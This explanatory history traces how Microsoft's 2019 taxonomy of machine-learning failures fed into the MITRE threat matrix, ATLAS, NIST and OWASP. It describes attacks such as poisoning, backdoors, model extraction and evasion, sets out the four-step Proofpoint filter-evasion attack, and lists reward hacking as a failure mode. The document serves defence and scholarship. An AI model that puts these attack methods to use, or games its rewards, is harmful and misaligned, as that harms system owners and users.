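# How Microsoft's AI failure and threat concepts spread into MITRE, NIST and industry frameworks

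## What Microsoft published and the frameworks that came after it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Engineers might show such a system, or model, thousands of labelled X-rays while a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers match the labels. In November 2019, researchers at Microsoft and Harvard published a list of the ways these systems fail. In October 2020, Microsoft, the research organisation MITRE and partners released a matrix of attacks on them, which became MITRE ATLAS. Similar categories now appear in terminology from NIST (the US standards institute), in the risk lists of OWASP (a community of software security practitioners), and in government guidance and law. Some of the similarity may come from Microsoft's work, and some from academic papers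 that all of these bodies drew on.

### Attacks without a break-in

Ordinary computer security is largely about stopping intruders from gaining access by, for example, stealing a password or exploiting a programming error. An attacker can target a model without breaking in, because many companies let customers send it inputs and read its answers. With enough tries, an attacker may find inputs that produce wrong answers, or collect enough answers to build a copy. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current NIST terminology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call an attack "black-box" when the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's insides. They rate such attacks the most practical kind because they require only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

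Older security terms describe these failures poorly. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) report in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* that developers and lawyers who saw descriptions of the failures often mistook them for familiar attacks such as data exfiltration, the theft of files. Copying a model through its answers has much the same result as theft, but no file leaves the company, and the logs may contain only a customer's queries.

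Seven attacks recur throughout the frameworks. Most of the examples below come from the 2019 taxonomy.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer | Noise in an X-ray image turns a "normal" reading into "abnormal" |
| Poisoning | Corrupts a model through its training data or its parameters | Twitter users sent abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Tay began to post abuse itself |
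| Model extraction | Rebuilds a model from its answers to queries | Researchers recovered a credit-risk model with 1,150 queries, within ten minutes |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features or training data from a model's outputs | Researchers reconstructed a person's face from a name and access to the model |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in a model's training data | Someone who holds a patient's record learns that a hospital's model trained on it |
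| Backdoor | Plants a hidden trigger in a model that otherwise behaves normally | A road-sign model reads a stop sign as a speed limit only when the sign carries a special sticker |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model, dataset or software component before the victim uses it | An attacker alters a model in a public repository, and a developer builds it into a product |

These categories overlap. An attacker can plant a backdoor by corrupting training data, and a tampered model in a public repository may contain one. The names also vary. In 2019, Microsoft called evasion a "perturbation attack" and extraction "model stealing". A later Microsoft page, *AI/ML systems adversarial threat modeling*, pairs technical names with plain ones, such as "model tricking" for evasion and "model contamination" for poisoning.

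Some of the experiments behind the examples produced large effects. In a poisoning study that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, a model recommended doses of warfarin, an anti-clotting drug. When the researchers made 8% of the training samples malicious, the recommended dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. In the study of reconstructed faces, people who saw the reconstruction picked the right person out of a line-up 95% of the time.

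### The 2019 taxonomy

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover of Microsoft wrote *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* with David O'Brien and Salome Viljoen of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society and Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School. They explained that more than 200 papers on attacks had appeared in two years, too many for practitioners to follow, let alone lawyers and policymakers. Their stated aim was to give all these groups a "common vernacular".

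In its launch announcement, *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems* (2019), Microsoft said there was "no common terminology today" for these threats because vocabulary varied from one research paper to the next. The taxonomy makes a more modest claim. It cites earlier surveys of attacks and earlier lists of accidents, and presents combining the two as its own contribution. It illustrates most of its entries with other people's published experiments, so the attacks themselves were not Microsoft's discoveries.

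An intentional failure, in the taxonomy's terms, is one that an adversary causes by trying to subvert the system. An unintentional failure arises without an attacker, when a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". There are 11 of the former and 6 of the latter:

- Intentional, with no violation of access rules: perturbation attack; poisoning attack; model inversion; membership inference; model stealing; reprogramming (making a model do a task its creators never intended); adversarial example in the physical domain (such as eyewear that fools face recognition).
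- Intentional, with a violation of access rules: malicious provider recovering a customer's training data; attacking the supply chain; backdoor; exploiting software dependencies (using ordinary bugs in the code around a model).
- Unintentional: reward hacking (a system that learns from rewards earns them in a way its designers did not want); side effects (it disrupts its surroundings on the way to its goal); distributional shifts (it cannot adapt when conditions change); natural adversarial examples (unaltered inputs that still fool it); common corruption (tilted, zoomed or noisy images defeat it); incomplete testing (nobody tried it under realistic conditions).

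For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues also recorded whether it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that security engineers traditionally protect. They also devised the division by access rules, which drew an objection almost at once. In a review on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), a threat-modelling specialist took up the X-ray example, arguing that someone who alters an X-ray still needs special privileges to put it back into the hospital's image store, and that tampering is itself a traditional kind of misuse. The objection is sound for the X-ray but does not apply to model stealing, where the attacker sends only permitted queries. Whether an evasion attack needs a break-in depends on the attacker's position in relation to the system, which a yes-or-no column cannot record. Siva Kumar and colleagues also noted that when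 a provider recovers a customer's training data, the contract may decide whether there is any violation.

After a first version in 2018, the authors tested the list with teams across Microsoft and with "23 external partners, standards organization, and governments". It is unclear whether the 23 include the standards organization and the governments. Outsiders therefore contributed to the taxonomy before publication, but the authors name none of the reviewers, so we can't tell whether anyone from MITRE or NIST was among them.

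Microsoft also used the list internally. It revised its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), the security practices its engineers follow when building software, and released two companion documents. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) lists questions for developers to ask in a security review and describes each attack and its countermeasures. The accompanying bug bar (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is a guide to sorting the intentional failures, written for the people who handle reported vulnerabilities.

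### The 2020 survey

Three months after the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reported on interviews at 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each one, the Microsoft team interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. The main finding was that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems and wanted guidance. Microsoft repeated that figure when it released the threat matrix in October 2020.

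The body of the paper, however, reports that 22 of 25 organisations lacked the tools and that another three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. The headline figure is correct only if those three are also counted as lacking the tools. The correction changes little, since 22 of 28 is still 79%.

Similarly, only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, more worried about fraudulent emails and malware, said the subject "looks futuristic". Some respondents assumed that the large companies behind popular machine learning software had already hardened it against attack.

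The interviewers then went through the 11 attacks in the 2019 taxonomy with each organisation and asked which would hurt it most. Poisoning came first with 10 votes, followed by model stealing with 6, model inversion and backdoors with 4 each, membership inference with 3 and adversarial examples with 2. The other five attacks got none. The votes add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations had only one. The authors suggest that Tay's notoriety may explain the fear of poisoning. Because the respondents chose from Microsoft's list, the ranking cannot show whether they would have categorised the threats the same way.

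Siva Kumar and colleagues acknowledged other limits of the sample. It included no startups, leaned towards security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, and came mostly from the United States and Europe. The interviews also left out accidental failures. The survey is therefore good evidence that a group of fairly security-conscious organisations felt unprepared in early 2020, but weaker evidence about industry as a whole. The researchers also asked for a curated repository of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of MITRE's existing catalogue of intrusions.

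Later surveys have asked related questions without repeating this one. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a questionnaire study of practitioners, found that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones, which makes the analyst's word "futuristic" seem more reasonable. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used the 2020 interviews as a model. It found that professionals with a security education worried more about these attacks, while an education in machine learning made no clear difference. The study had only 12 respondents, so the result is tentative at best. In the World Economic Forum's broader 2025 outlook on cybersecurity, quoted by Cisco, 37% of organisations reported having a process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment. Microsoft asked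 a different question, so the two figures do not show a trend.

### MITRE, NIST and OWASP

MITRE is a not-for-profit organisation that runs six federally funded research centres for US government agencies, according to its *R&D Centers*. Security analysts know it best for ATT&CK, a catalogue of how intruders behave in computer networks. MITRE's *Get Started* defines ATT&CK's "tactics" as the reasons for an intruder's actions and its "techniques" as the ways the intruder carries them out. Stealing passwords, for example, is a tactic, and each method of stealing them is a technique. Analysts use the catalogue to write rules that detect each technique, compare reports of intrusions in shared terms, and plan mock attacks on their own organisations. Its entries are based on behaviour observed in real intrusions, whereas the 2019 taxonomy relies mostly on laboratory demonstrations. The 2020 threat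 matrix and its successor, ATLAS, follow ATT&CK's format.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published NIST AI 100-2, a terminology with definitions, a classification of attacks and a discussion of defences. NIST addresses it to people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues also intend it to inform other standards and future practice guides. Compliance is voluntary. The edition numbered 2023 came out on 4 January 2024, and its successor on 24 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats*.

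OWASP, originally the Open Web Application Security Project, writes for developers. It is a nonprofit foundation with hundreds of local chapters and tens of thousands of members. Volunteers create and maintain its projects, which it describes as vendor neutral. Its best-known product is the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most critical security risks to web applications. OWASP calls the list an awareness document and says it represents a broad consensus.

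MITRE, NIST and OWASP describe the same attack for different purposes. A catalogue like MITRE's files poisoning under an attacker's goal, as a method that an analyst might try to detect. A NIST terminology has to define it precisely enough for other standards to build on the definition. An OWASP list presents it to developers as one of several risks that need their attention. Each body would have reshaped borrowed material for its own readers, so differences in form between these documents reveal little about where their ideas came from.

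### Timeline, 2018–2026

- 2018: initial version of the Microsoft and Harvard taxonomy.
- December 2018: *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft*, which Microsoft (2019) announced on its security blog on 7 February 2019.
- 2019: NIST's draft terminology of adversarial machine learning.
- November 2019: *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* and the bug bar, which Microsoft announced together on 6 December.
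- February 2020: Microsoft's survey of 28 organisations.
- 22 October 2020: the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, from Microsoft, MITRE and partners.
- June 2021: MITRE ATLAS.
- 9 December 2021: Microsoft's AI security risk assessment framework, in Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021).
- August 2023: the Microsoft Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems, in Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023).
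- 4 January 2024: NIST AI 100-2, 2023 edition.
- 24 March 2025: NIST AI 100-2, 2025 edition.
- 3 February 2026: *Microsoft SDL: Evolving security practices for an AI-powered world*, from Microsoft (2026).

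## Three explanations of the shared vocabulary

Microsoft may have supplied the vocabulary that these frameworks share, with the other bodies adopting it (seeding). Microsoft and the other bodies may instead have all taken the terms from the same academic literature reviews (common descent). Or each body may have kept the terms its own readers could use, regardless of who used them first (selection by audience).

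### Seeding

The best evidence for seeding is Microsoft's own account. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted the 2019 taxonomy to provide a common vernacular and serve as a "common platform" that engineers could build into their existing practices. They called it a living document and promised to add new failures as researchers found them.

When Microsoft announced the 2020 threat matrix, which reuses some of the taxonomy's wording, it wrote that it had worked with MITRE to create the matrix and was "seeding this framework" with attacks that both organisations had vetted as effective against systems in commercial use. It also contributed lessons from its own experience, such as its finding that attackers steal a model mainly to prepare an evasion attack. In the same announcement, Microsoft directed readers to the taxonomy, the threat-modelling guide and the bug bar.

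Microsoft had a finished text, wanted it used, and had a direct channel to MITRE. Its channels to NIST and OWASP are much less clear. Microsoft's own claim is narrower than the seeding explanation. It said it had seeded one matrix, together with MITRE, and it credited academics with "sounding the alarm since 2004". The idea that Microsoft's vocabulary then spread to the other frameworks is an interpretation of the record, and no named source argues for it.

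### Common descent

Most of the attack names were in print before 2019. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces the earliest work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter while leaving it readable.

An influential classification followed two years later. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks along three lines:

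- Influence: a causative attack alters the training, while an exploratory attack only probes the system.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns particular inputs, while an indiscriminate one concerns a broad class of them.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

An attacker who trains an intrusion detector to ignore one known exploit is mounting a causative, targeted integrity attack. Barreno and colleagues also noticed that the boundary a system draws between normal and suspicious inputs might reveal confidential facts about its training data. Model inversion and membership inference attacks later exploited this kind of leak.

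"Poisoning" and "evasion" gradually became more common than "causative" and "exploratory" as names for these attacks. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added privacy to the list of violations. They kept "causative" and "exploratory" as headings but used the newer terms in the text, for example when they described how junk traffic could "poison" a network monitor during training. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) used the word in its title for attacks on a common type of classifier. By 2017, Biggio and Roli described "poisoning" and "evasion" as the more common names for causative and exploratory attacks.

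Researchers introduced or popularised the other main names over the next few years:

- Adversarial example: Szegedy and colleagues coined the term, according to Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*. Biggio and Roli date that work to 2014.
- Model inversion: Fredrikson and colleagues first inferred patients' genetic markers from a model that predicted drug doses. In 2015 they published the reconstructions of faces that Microsoft later cited.
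- Model stealing: Tramèr and colleagues used "stealing" in the title of a 2016 paper.
- Membership inference: Shokri and colleagues published the attack under this name in 2017.
- Backdoor: Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built the road-sign model with the hidden trigger. Their subtitle already refers to the "machine learning model supply chain".
- Reprogramming: Elsayed and colleagues published "adversarial reprogramming" in 2018.

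Siva Kumar and colleagues cite the papers on inversion, stealing, membership inference, backdoors and reprogramming in their footnotes.

Surveys had also begun to collect the attacks in one place. Biggio and Roli's summary table includes evasion, poisoning, model extraction and model inversion. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, listed those four and membership inference about a year before Microsoft published. These are five of the seven attacks that recur throughout the frameworks, and *BadNets* had covered the other two. Papernot and colleagues had already made the complaint about terminology in 2016, when they regretted that there had been few efforts to develop a "unified lexicon". They also sorted attacks by confidentiality, integrity and availability, as Microsoft later did.

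NIST's drafters described a process that closely fits common descent. For *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), Tabassi, Burns and colleagues found sources through keyword searches and looked for the terms most common among authors. They noted "much overlap" between the surveys, which often cited the same papers. Their main sources include Chakraborty and colleagues' survey, which the 2019 taxonomy cites.

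Four of the draft's five authors worked at MITRE, so some MITRE staff had studied the academic vocabulary a year before the threat matrix appeared and did not need to learn the term "poisoning" from Microsoft. This is strong evidence about one NIST draft and about what those staff knew. It is again an inference that all the frameworks share this academic origin, and no named person has argued for it.

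### Selection by audience

Microsoft designed the 2020 threat matrix for security analysts. It used ATT&CK's format so that they would not have to learn a new one, and it wanted them to focus on realistic threats. Tabassi and colleagues wrote mainly for machine learning researchers and practitioners. They excluded general machine learning terms and the names of specific published algorithms from their glossary. Where definitions varied, they favored recent, general and widely used ones.

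The intended readers of the 2019 taxonomy included lawyers and policymakers, so some of its material is of little use to an analyst. In the entry on supply-chain attacks, Siva Kumar and colleagues ask whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US computer-crime law, covers someone who tampers with a publicly hosted model, and whether a developer who unknowingly uses that model is liable for a customer's losses.

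None of these choices depends on who coined a term. Tabassi and colleagues state that their references are not meant "to assign originator credit". A body that works this way could use Microsoft's material without crediting it as the origin, so a missing citation is only weak evidence against influence.

Selection by audience is an interpretation of these stated purposes and has no named advocate. It also explains less than the other two. A body's readers may determine which terms it keeps, but this doesn't explain where the terms came from, so selection still requires seeding or common descent.

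### What was Microsoft's own

Once the academic names are set aside, a few features of the 2019 taxonomy remain that could serve as markers of influence:

- "Perturbation attack" as the heading for evasion. The phrase alone is not unique, since Tabassi and colleagues use it in their glossary for one attack on autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs. They call the general category evasion.
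- A separate category for a malicious provider who recovers a customer's training data. The experiment behind it was other people's work, but the surveys by Biggio and Roli and by Chakraborty and colleagues do not list it as a main type of attack.
- The column on whether an attack violates access rules.
- The combination of attacks and accidents in one list. Papernot and colleagues had put AI's effects on the safety of society outside their scope, and Tabassi and colleagues excluded unintentional causes such as design flaws.
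- What looks like a slip in the entry on poisoning. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an indiscriminate form that works like a denial of service, yet they record harm only to integrity. Barreno and colleagues would have classed it as an attack on availability.

The last of these is the least reliable marker, because another author could easily make the same simplification. The access column is the most reliable, since two groups would have no obvious reason to invent it separately.

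### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What later frameworks should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding | Sentences that began with Microsoft, citations of the 2019 taxonomy, and its unusual names and categories | Likeness only in features that the surveys already shared |
| Common descent | Likeness where the surveys agreed, and differences where they disagreed | Shared features that appear in Microsoft's work and in no earlier paper |
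| Selection by audience | Different omissions in each framework, matching its readers' needs | The same omissions everywhere, or material that a framework's readers cannot use |

The surveys disagreed on some points, so the prediction for common descent can be tested. Barreno and colleagues call an attack "targeted" when it concerns particular inputs. Chakraborty and colleagues use "targeted misclassification" for forcing a particular wrong answer, such as making a model read any image as a "go" sign. Biggio and Roli warned that the two uses could cause confusion. If later authors drew on the surveys independently, some of that confusion should remain in their frameworks.

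If the frameworks selected concepts to suit their audiences, their omissions should be predictable. A catalogue for security analysts would leave out questions about liability, as well as accidents, which involve no intruder to detect. A terminology for researchers would keep fine distinctions, such as the one Tabassi and colleagues draw between corrupting the labels on training data and corrupting the data itself. A list for developers would favour things they control, such as which models they download.

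### Why shared terms prove nothing

Both seeding and common descent predict that the word "poisoning" will appear in ATLAS and in the NIST taxonomy, so finding it there favours neither. Evidence helps only when it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. This is why scholars who work out which medieval manuscript was copied from which rely on shared mistakes. Two scribes could find the correct text in many places, but they would rarely make the same odd mistake independently.

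NIST's 2019 draft contains a mistake of this kind. Tabassi and colleagues wrote that the attacker in membership inference determines whether data points "belong to the same distribution as the training dataset", when the attacker actually determines whether they were in that dataset. A new patient may closely resemble the patients in a hospital's training data without being one of them. Chakraborty and colleagues had used almost the same phrase the year before, whereas Siva Kumar and colleagues defined the attack correctly. The drafters gave the right meaning elsewhere, so they understood the attack. The odd phrase suggests that they took this definition from Chakraborty's survey, or a text related to it, rather than from an early copy of Microsoft's list.

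Copied sentences also need tracing, because Microsoft's text itself copies from earlier papers. In its definition of poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model "so that predictions on new data will be modified in the testing phase". Those words come from *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), the study behind the warfarin example. The entry on backdoors repeats a long description by Gu and colleagues almost word for word, including "which we will refer to as the backdoor trigger", where "we" originally meant a team at New York University. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite both papers and mark some other borrowed passages as quotations, but not these.

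A later framework that contains either sentence may therefore owe it to the original paper. The poisoning sentence is especially unreliable evidence in NIST's case, because Alina Oprea is an author of both the 2018 study and the current NIST taxonomy and could have reused her own wording. Jagielski and colleagues wrote that the attacker wants to "corrupt the learning model", which Microsoft changed to "contaminate the machine model". A later document that repeats Microsoft's slightly odd phrase almost certainly derives from Microsoft's text.

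Other kinds of evidence are weaker:

- A citation of the 2019 taxonomy shows that the later authors knew of it, but not which ideas they took from it.
- Shared authors show an opportunity for influence, though the direction can be hard to establish. One of Huang's co-authors worked at Microsoft Research, so even the line between Microsoft and the academic literature is blurred.
- Dates are best at ruling things out. Tabassi and colleagues released their draft on 30 October 2019, before Microsoft published the taxonomy, so they cannot have copied the published version. They could in principle have seen an earlier one, since Microsoft had been consulting outsiders.

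All three explanations can be true of the same framework, and even of a single entry in it. An attack's name may come from a 2016 paper and its definition from Microsoft, while the analysts who will use the catalogue determine its category. Tracing each name, sentence and category separately makes more sense than looking for one source for a whole framework.

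## From Microsoft's attack list to the 2020 threat matrix and ATLAS

The link from the 2019 taxonomy to the 2020 threat matrix is the easiest to test, because drafts of the matrix still exist. MITRE kept the project in a public repository on GitHub, which keeps a dated record of every change. On 29 September 2020, about three weeks before the release, MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) was still a single page of draft text. It included a primer for security analysts, "Adversarial ML 101", with a table of nine attacks, eight of which come from the 2019 taxonomy.

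### The draft of September 2020

| 2019 taxonomy | Draft of 29 September 2020 | Change in the one-line description |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attack | Evasion attack | Adds that an attacker can find the right query algorithmically |
| Poisoning attack | Poisoning attack | Little or none |
| Model inversion | Model inversion | Little or none |
| Membership inference | Membership inference | Little or none |
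| Model stealing | Model stealing | Specifies a "functionally equivalent" copy, about as faithful as the original |
| Reprogramming | Reprogramming | Little or none |
| Attacking the supply chain | Attacking the supply chain | Little or none |
| Exploiting software dependencies | Exploiting software dependencies | Adds attacks through hardware |
| Adversarial example in the physical domain | No row | |
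| Malicious provider recovering training data | No row | |
| Backdoor | No row | |
| No row | Model replication | New |

The matching sentences are much better evidence of copying than the shared names. In both tables, a supply-chain attacker "compromises the ML models as it is being downloaded for use", with "it" referring to the plural "models". Two people are unlikely to make that mistake independently, so whoever wrote the draft was working from Microsoft's text. That writer may well have been Siva Kumar. The draft gives his Microsoft address for questions and requests for the editable matrix, and leaves MITRE to build an interactive version.

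The team still dropped some of Microsoft's choices. It replaced "perturbation attack" with "evasion", the more common name, and left out all six unintentional failures because they involve no intruder for an analyst to look for. It also removed the column on whether an attack violates access rules, which was the most reliable marker of Microsoft's influence. Because the team dropped that column at the first step, in a text that plainly copies Microsoft's, its absence from a later framework would be only weak evidence that the framework was developed independently.

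The new row, model replication, differs from model stealing mainly in the quality of the copy, which is generally lower. The draft's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages because it considered the full version too dangerous. Two researchers used the public documentation to gather similar training data, adapted a public model called Grover, and released their own version before OpenAI released the largest one. None of the recorded steps involves a query to OpenAI's model. Calling this an attack is a stretch, and the case probably would not meet the repository's own condition that new cases target a production, commercial system.

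The draft also repeated Microsoft's arguments for taking the problem seriously, but less accurately. In its October announcement, Microsoft quoted a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 30% of "all AI cyberattacks" through 2022 would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples. The draft changed this to 30% of cyberattacks, a far larger number. It also turned Microsoft's finding that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools into a claim that 25 "did not know how to secure their ML systems". Both errors remain in MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, the last version of the repository's front page.

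### The table that MITRE and Microsoft released

The released version compares quite differently with the 2019 taxonomy. MITRE (2020) still had the nine-row table in its repository on 12 October. By 23 October, the day after the announcement, MITRE's *Adversarial Machine Learning 101* (2020) had only five rows: model evasion, functional extraction (the new name for model stealing), model poisoning, model inversion, and traditional attacks, which rely on established intrusion methods. According to the extraction entry, the attacker can examine the copy offline before attacking the original.

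Several of the 2019 entries appear only in the descriptions of these five. Backdoors had no row in the September draft but reappear here as something an attacker can create by poisoning. Reprogramming is described as another result of poisoning, and membership inference is described as a follow-up to inversion. Supply-chain attacks and software dependencies have no rows and presumably fall under traditional attacks. Model replication has no row either, though the term still appears in the case studies.

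The released table keeps only traces of the 2019 sentences, such as the verb "contaminates" in the entry on poisoning. Someone who had only that table could suspect that it descends from Microsoft's, but would have trouble proving it without the September draft, which confirms the link. Because a few weeks of editing can remove nearly all the evidence of copying, any copying in the other frameworks may be hard to detect, as their early drafts are mostly not public.

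The new table also has a column recording whether each attack takes place during training or at inference, the stage when a finished model answers queries. Barreno and colleagues had drawn nearly the same distinction in 2006 between causative and exploratory attacks. Within a month, a table copied from Microsoft had replaced Microsoft's division by access rules with one that resembles the academic division. MITRE acknowledges in its primer that the distinction blurs when a system retrains on the queries it receives. Tay's users, for example, attacked its training through ordinary conversation.

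The repository's record does not show who wrote the new table, but the table's vocabulary resembles that of Will Pearce, a Microsoft contributor to the matrix. Pearce and Severi's (2021) talk, *Zen And The Art Of Adversarial ML*, also uses "functional extraction" for model theft. It places poisoning before deployment, and extraction, evasion, inference and inversion after it. If Pearce rewrote the table, one Microsoft text replaced another. This evidence is weak because the talk came after the matrix, and Pearce may have adopted the matrix's terms.

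The rewrite introduced a mistake that could help trace the matrix's influence on later frameworks. According to the entry on inversion, a successful attack lets the attacker then carry out membership inference. But membership inference does not require inversion, because the attacker can work directly from the model's answers about a record. If a later framework also makes membership inference depend on inversion, it is probably based on the matrix or something derived from it.

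### From kinds of attack to steps in an attack

The primer introduces the matrix, which uses the format of ATT&CK. This format changed the material more than any rewording did. The 2019 taxonomy lists kinds of attack in no particular sequence. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) explains that each column of the matrix is a tactic, such as reconnaissance or model evasion, and each cell is a technique for carrying it out. An attacker might begin with reconnaissance, by reading research papers, code repositories and press releases about the target, or by experimenting with the application.

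In the September draft, MITRE describes two adjustments the team made to the ATT&CK format. ATT&CK's tactics refer to a corporate network, so "persistence" means keeping a foothold in that network. In the matrix, it means keeping a foothold in the machine learning subsystem. The team also colour-coded the techniques. Those in orange are specific to machine learning, while those in white come directly from ATT&CK and apply to any system.

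The colours came from the team's study of real attacks. Some attackers had relied entirely on traditional intrusion, some entirely on adversarial machine learning, and others on both. The 2019 column on access rules had also separated new threats from familiar ones, but it put each attack in only one of the two groups. The colours can show both kinds of technique in a single attack.

Two of the draft's case studies show why this was worth doing. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, had password-protected its source-code repository but misconfigured it, so an outsider could register as a new user. A security researcher did so and, without using any adversarial machine learning, gained access to credentials, copies of the company's applications and storage holding 70,000 video samples. The attack fits a technique already in ATT&CK, the use of a valid account, but has no natural place in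 the 2019 taxonomy.

The other case is an exercise in which Microsoft's red team (staff who play the attacker) tried to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. They gathered information about the target model, then used a valid account to find the model file and the training data. They used these to search offline for inputs that would fool the model, then sent those inputs to the live service through an exposed interface. To recognise the whole attack, an analyst would have had to watch for both stolen files and strange inputs.

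### The Proofpoint attack

The clearest example of a complete sequence is an attack on the email filter sold by the security company Proofpoint. Pearce and Nick Landers reported it, and according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*, two researchers presented it at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019. MITRE's *Case Studies Page* breaks it into four steps:

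1. The researchers collected the scores that Proofpoint's model gave to emails, which they could read in the email headers.
2. They used these scores to train a copy of the model.
3. They ran an algorithm against the copy to find out what kinds of email it would rate favourably.
4. They applied what they had learned to write malicious emails, which the real filter then scored favourably as well.

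The copy lets the attackers test emails as often as they like without Proofpoint noticing. They do nearly all the trial and error on their own machines and send the live filter only the emails that are likely to succeed.

In the 2019 taxonomy, this attack would be split across two unconnected rows, model stealing and perturbation. The matrix links them in order, which gives a defender more places to intervene. For example, Proofpoint could have made the first step much harder by leaving the scores out of the headers. The weakness has an entry, CVE-2019-20634, in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft was probably referring to this entry when it said in its announcement that 2020 brought the first one for a machine learning component in a commercial system.

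Microsoft had argued that attackers steal a model mainly to prepare an evasion attack. The Proofpoint case fits that claim well, as does a case study added later, in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an imitation of commercial translation services from their public output. Inputs that fooled the imitation also fooled the real services, causing Google Translate and Systran to change particular words, drop sentences or produce vulgar text. The GPT-2 case does not fit, because the researchers copied the model but never used the copy to attack the original. Microsoft and its partners chose which cases to include, so the collection cannot show how often real attackers steal models for this purpose.

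### Who contributed

The September draft lists 14 people from Microsoft, 4 from MITRE and 18 from ten other organisations. By the launch, Microsoft and MITRE had 11 partners. One of them, Two Six Labs, named the others in a statement as Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, Deep Instinct, PricewaterhouseCoopers, the University of Toronto, Cardiff University, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

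Siva Kumar and Snover of Microsoft, who wrote the 2019 taxonomy with three Harvard researchers, are both listed as contributors. The Harvard researchers are not, and the matrix leaves out the questions about law and liability that ran through the taxonomy. Four of Siva Kumar's co-authors on the survey of 28 organisations (Mario Goertzel, Andi Comissoneru, Matt Swann and Sharon Xia) also contributed, so several of the people who had asked for a repository of attacks helped build one.

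Blake Strom, who led the ATT&CK project at MITRE before moving to Microsoft, is also listed under Microsoft. Microsoft's staff could therefore also have brought the ATT&CK format to the partnership, which makes it harder to credit Microsoft with the content and MITRE with the format.

The academic literature could also influence the matrix directly through one of its contributors, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, who had regretted the lack of a unified lexicon in a 2016 paper. None of the people who wrote NIST's 2019 draft is listed as a contributor, although four of them worked at MITRE. Their colleagues on the matrix could have consulted them or read the draft, but the list contains no evidence that they did.

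MITRE's share of the work seems to have grown after the launch. The last version of the repository's front page lists 23 people from Microsoft and 21 from MITRE, up from 4. Newer contributors include Ant Group, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Citadel AI. These counts don't show how much each person contributed. Still, by 2021 the project depended much less on Microsoft's staff.

MITRE also wanted a shared vocabulary. Mikel Rodriguez, who oversaw its decision science research, hoped that "a common language or taxonomy" would improve communication between organisations, as VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks* reported.

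### What the first version left out

The team called the matrix a "first-cut attempt" and acknowledged that it included only known attack techniques and prescribed no definitive defences. The draft mentions some possible defences for future versions, such as training a model on adversarial examples, or rounding its confidence scores so that they reveal less to someone trying to copy the model.

The matrix also did not rank risks. A technique that one research team had demonstrated once could appear beside one that criminals used every week, with no indication of which an analyst should deal with first. Microsoft and MITRE had tried to compensate by including only attacks they had vetted.

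The matrix used ATT&CK's layout and many of its techniques, but the draft also notes that it was "not yet part of the ATT&CK matrix".

### ATLAS from 2021 to 2026

In June 2021, MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), with its own website. In the release notes, MITRE (2021) counted 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, and 13 case studies. By October, MITRE (2021) had added two more case studies and left the other totals unchanged.

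MITRE's *ATLAS*, a short description of the project, sets a looser standard of evidence than the 2020 matrix had. ATLAS draws on real-world observations, demonstrations by security teams, and "the state of the possible from academic research". A published experiment could now qualify without a successful attack on a commercial product, which gave academic work another route into the catalogue that did not depend on Microsoft.

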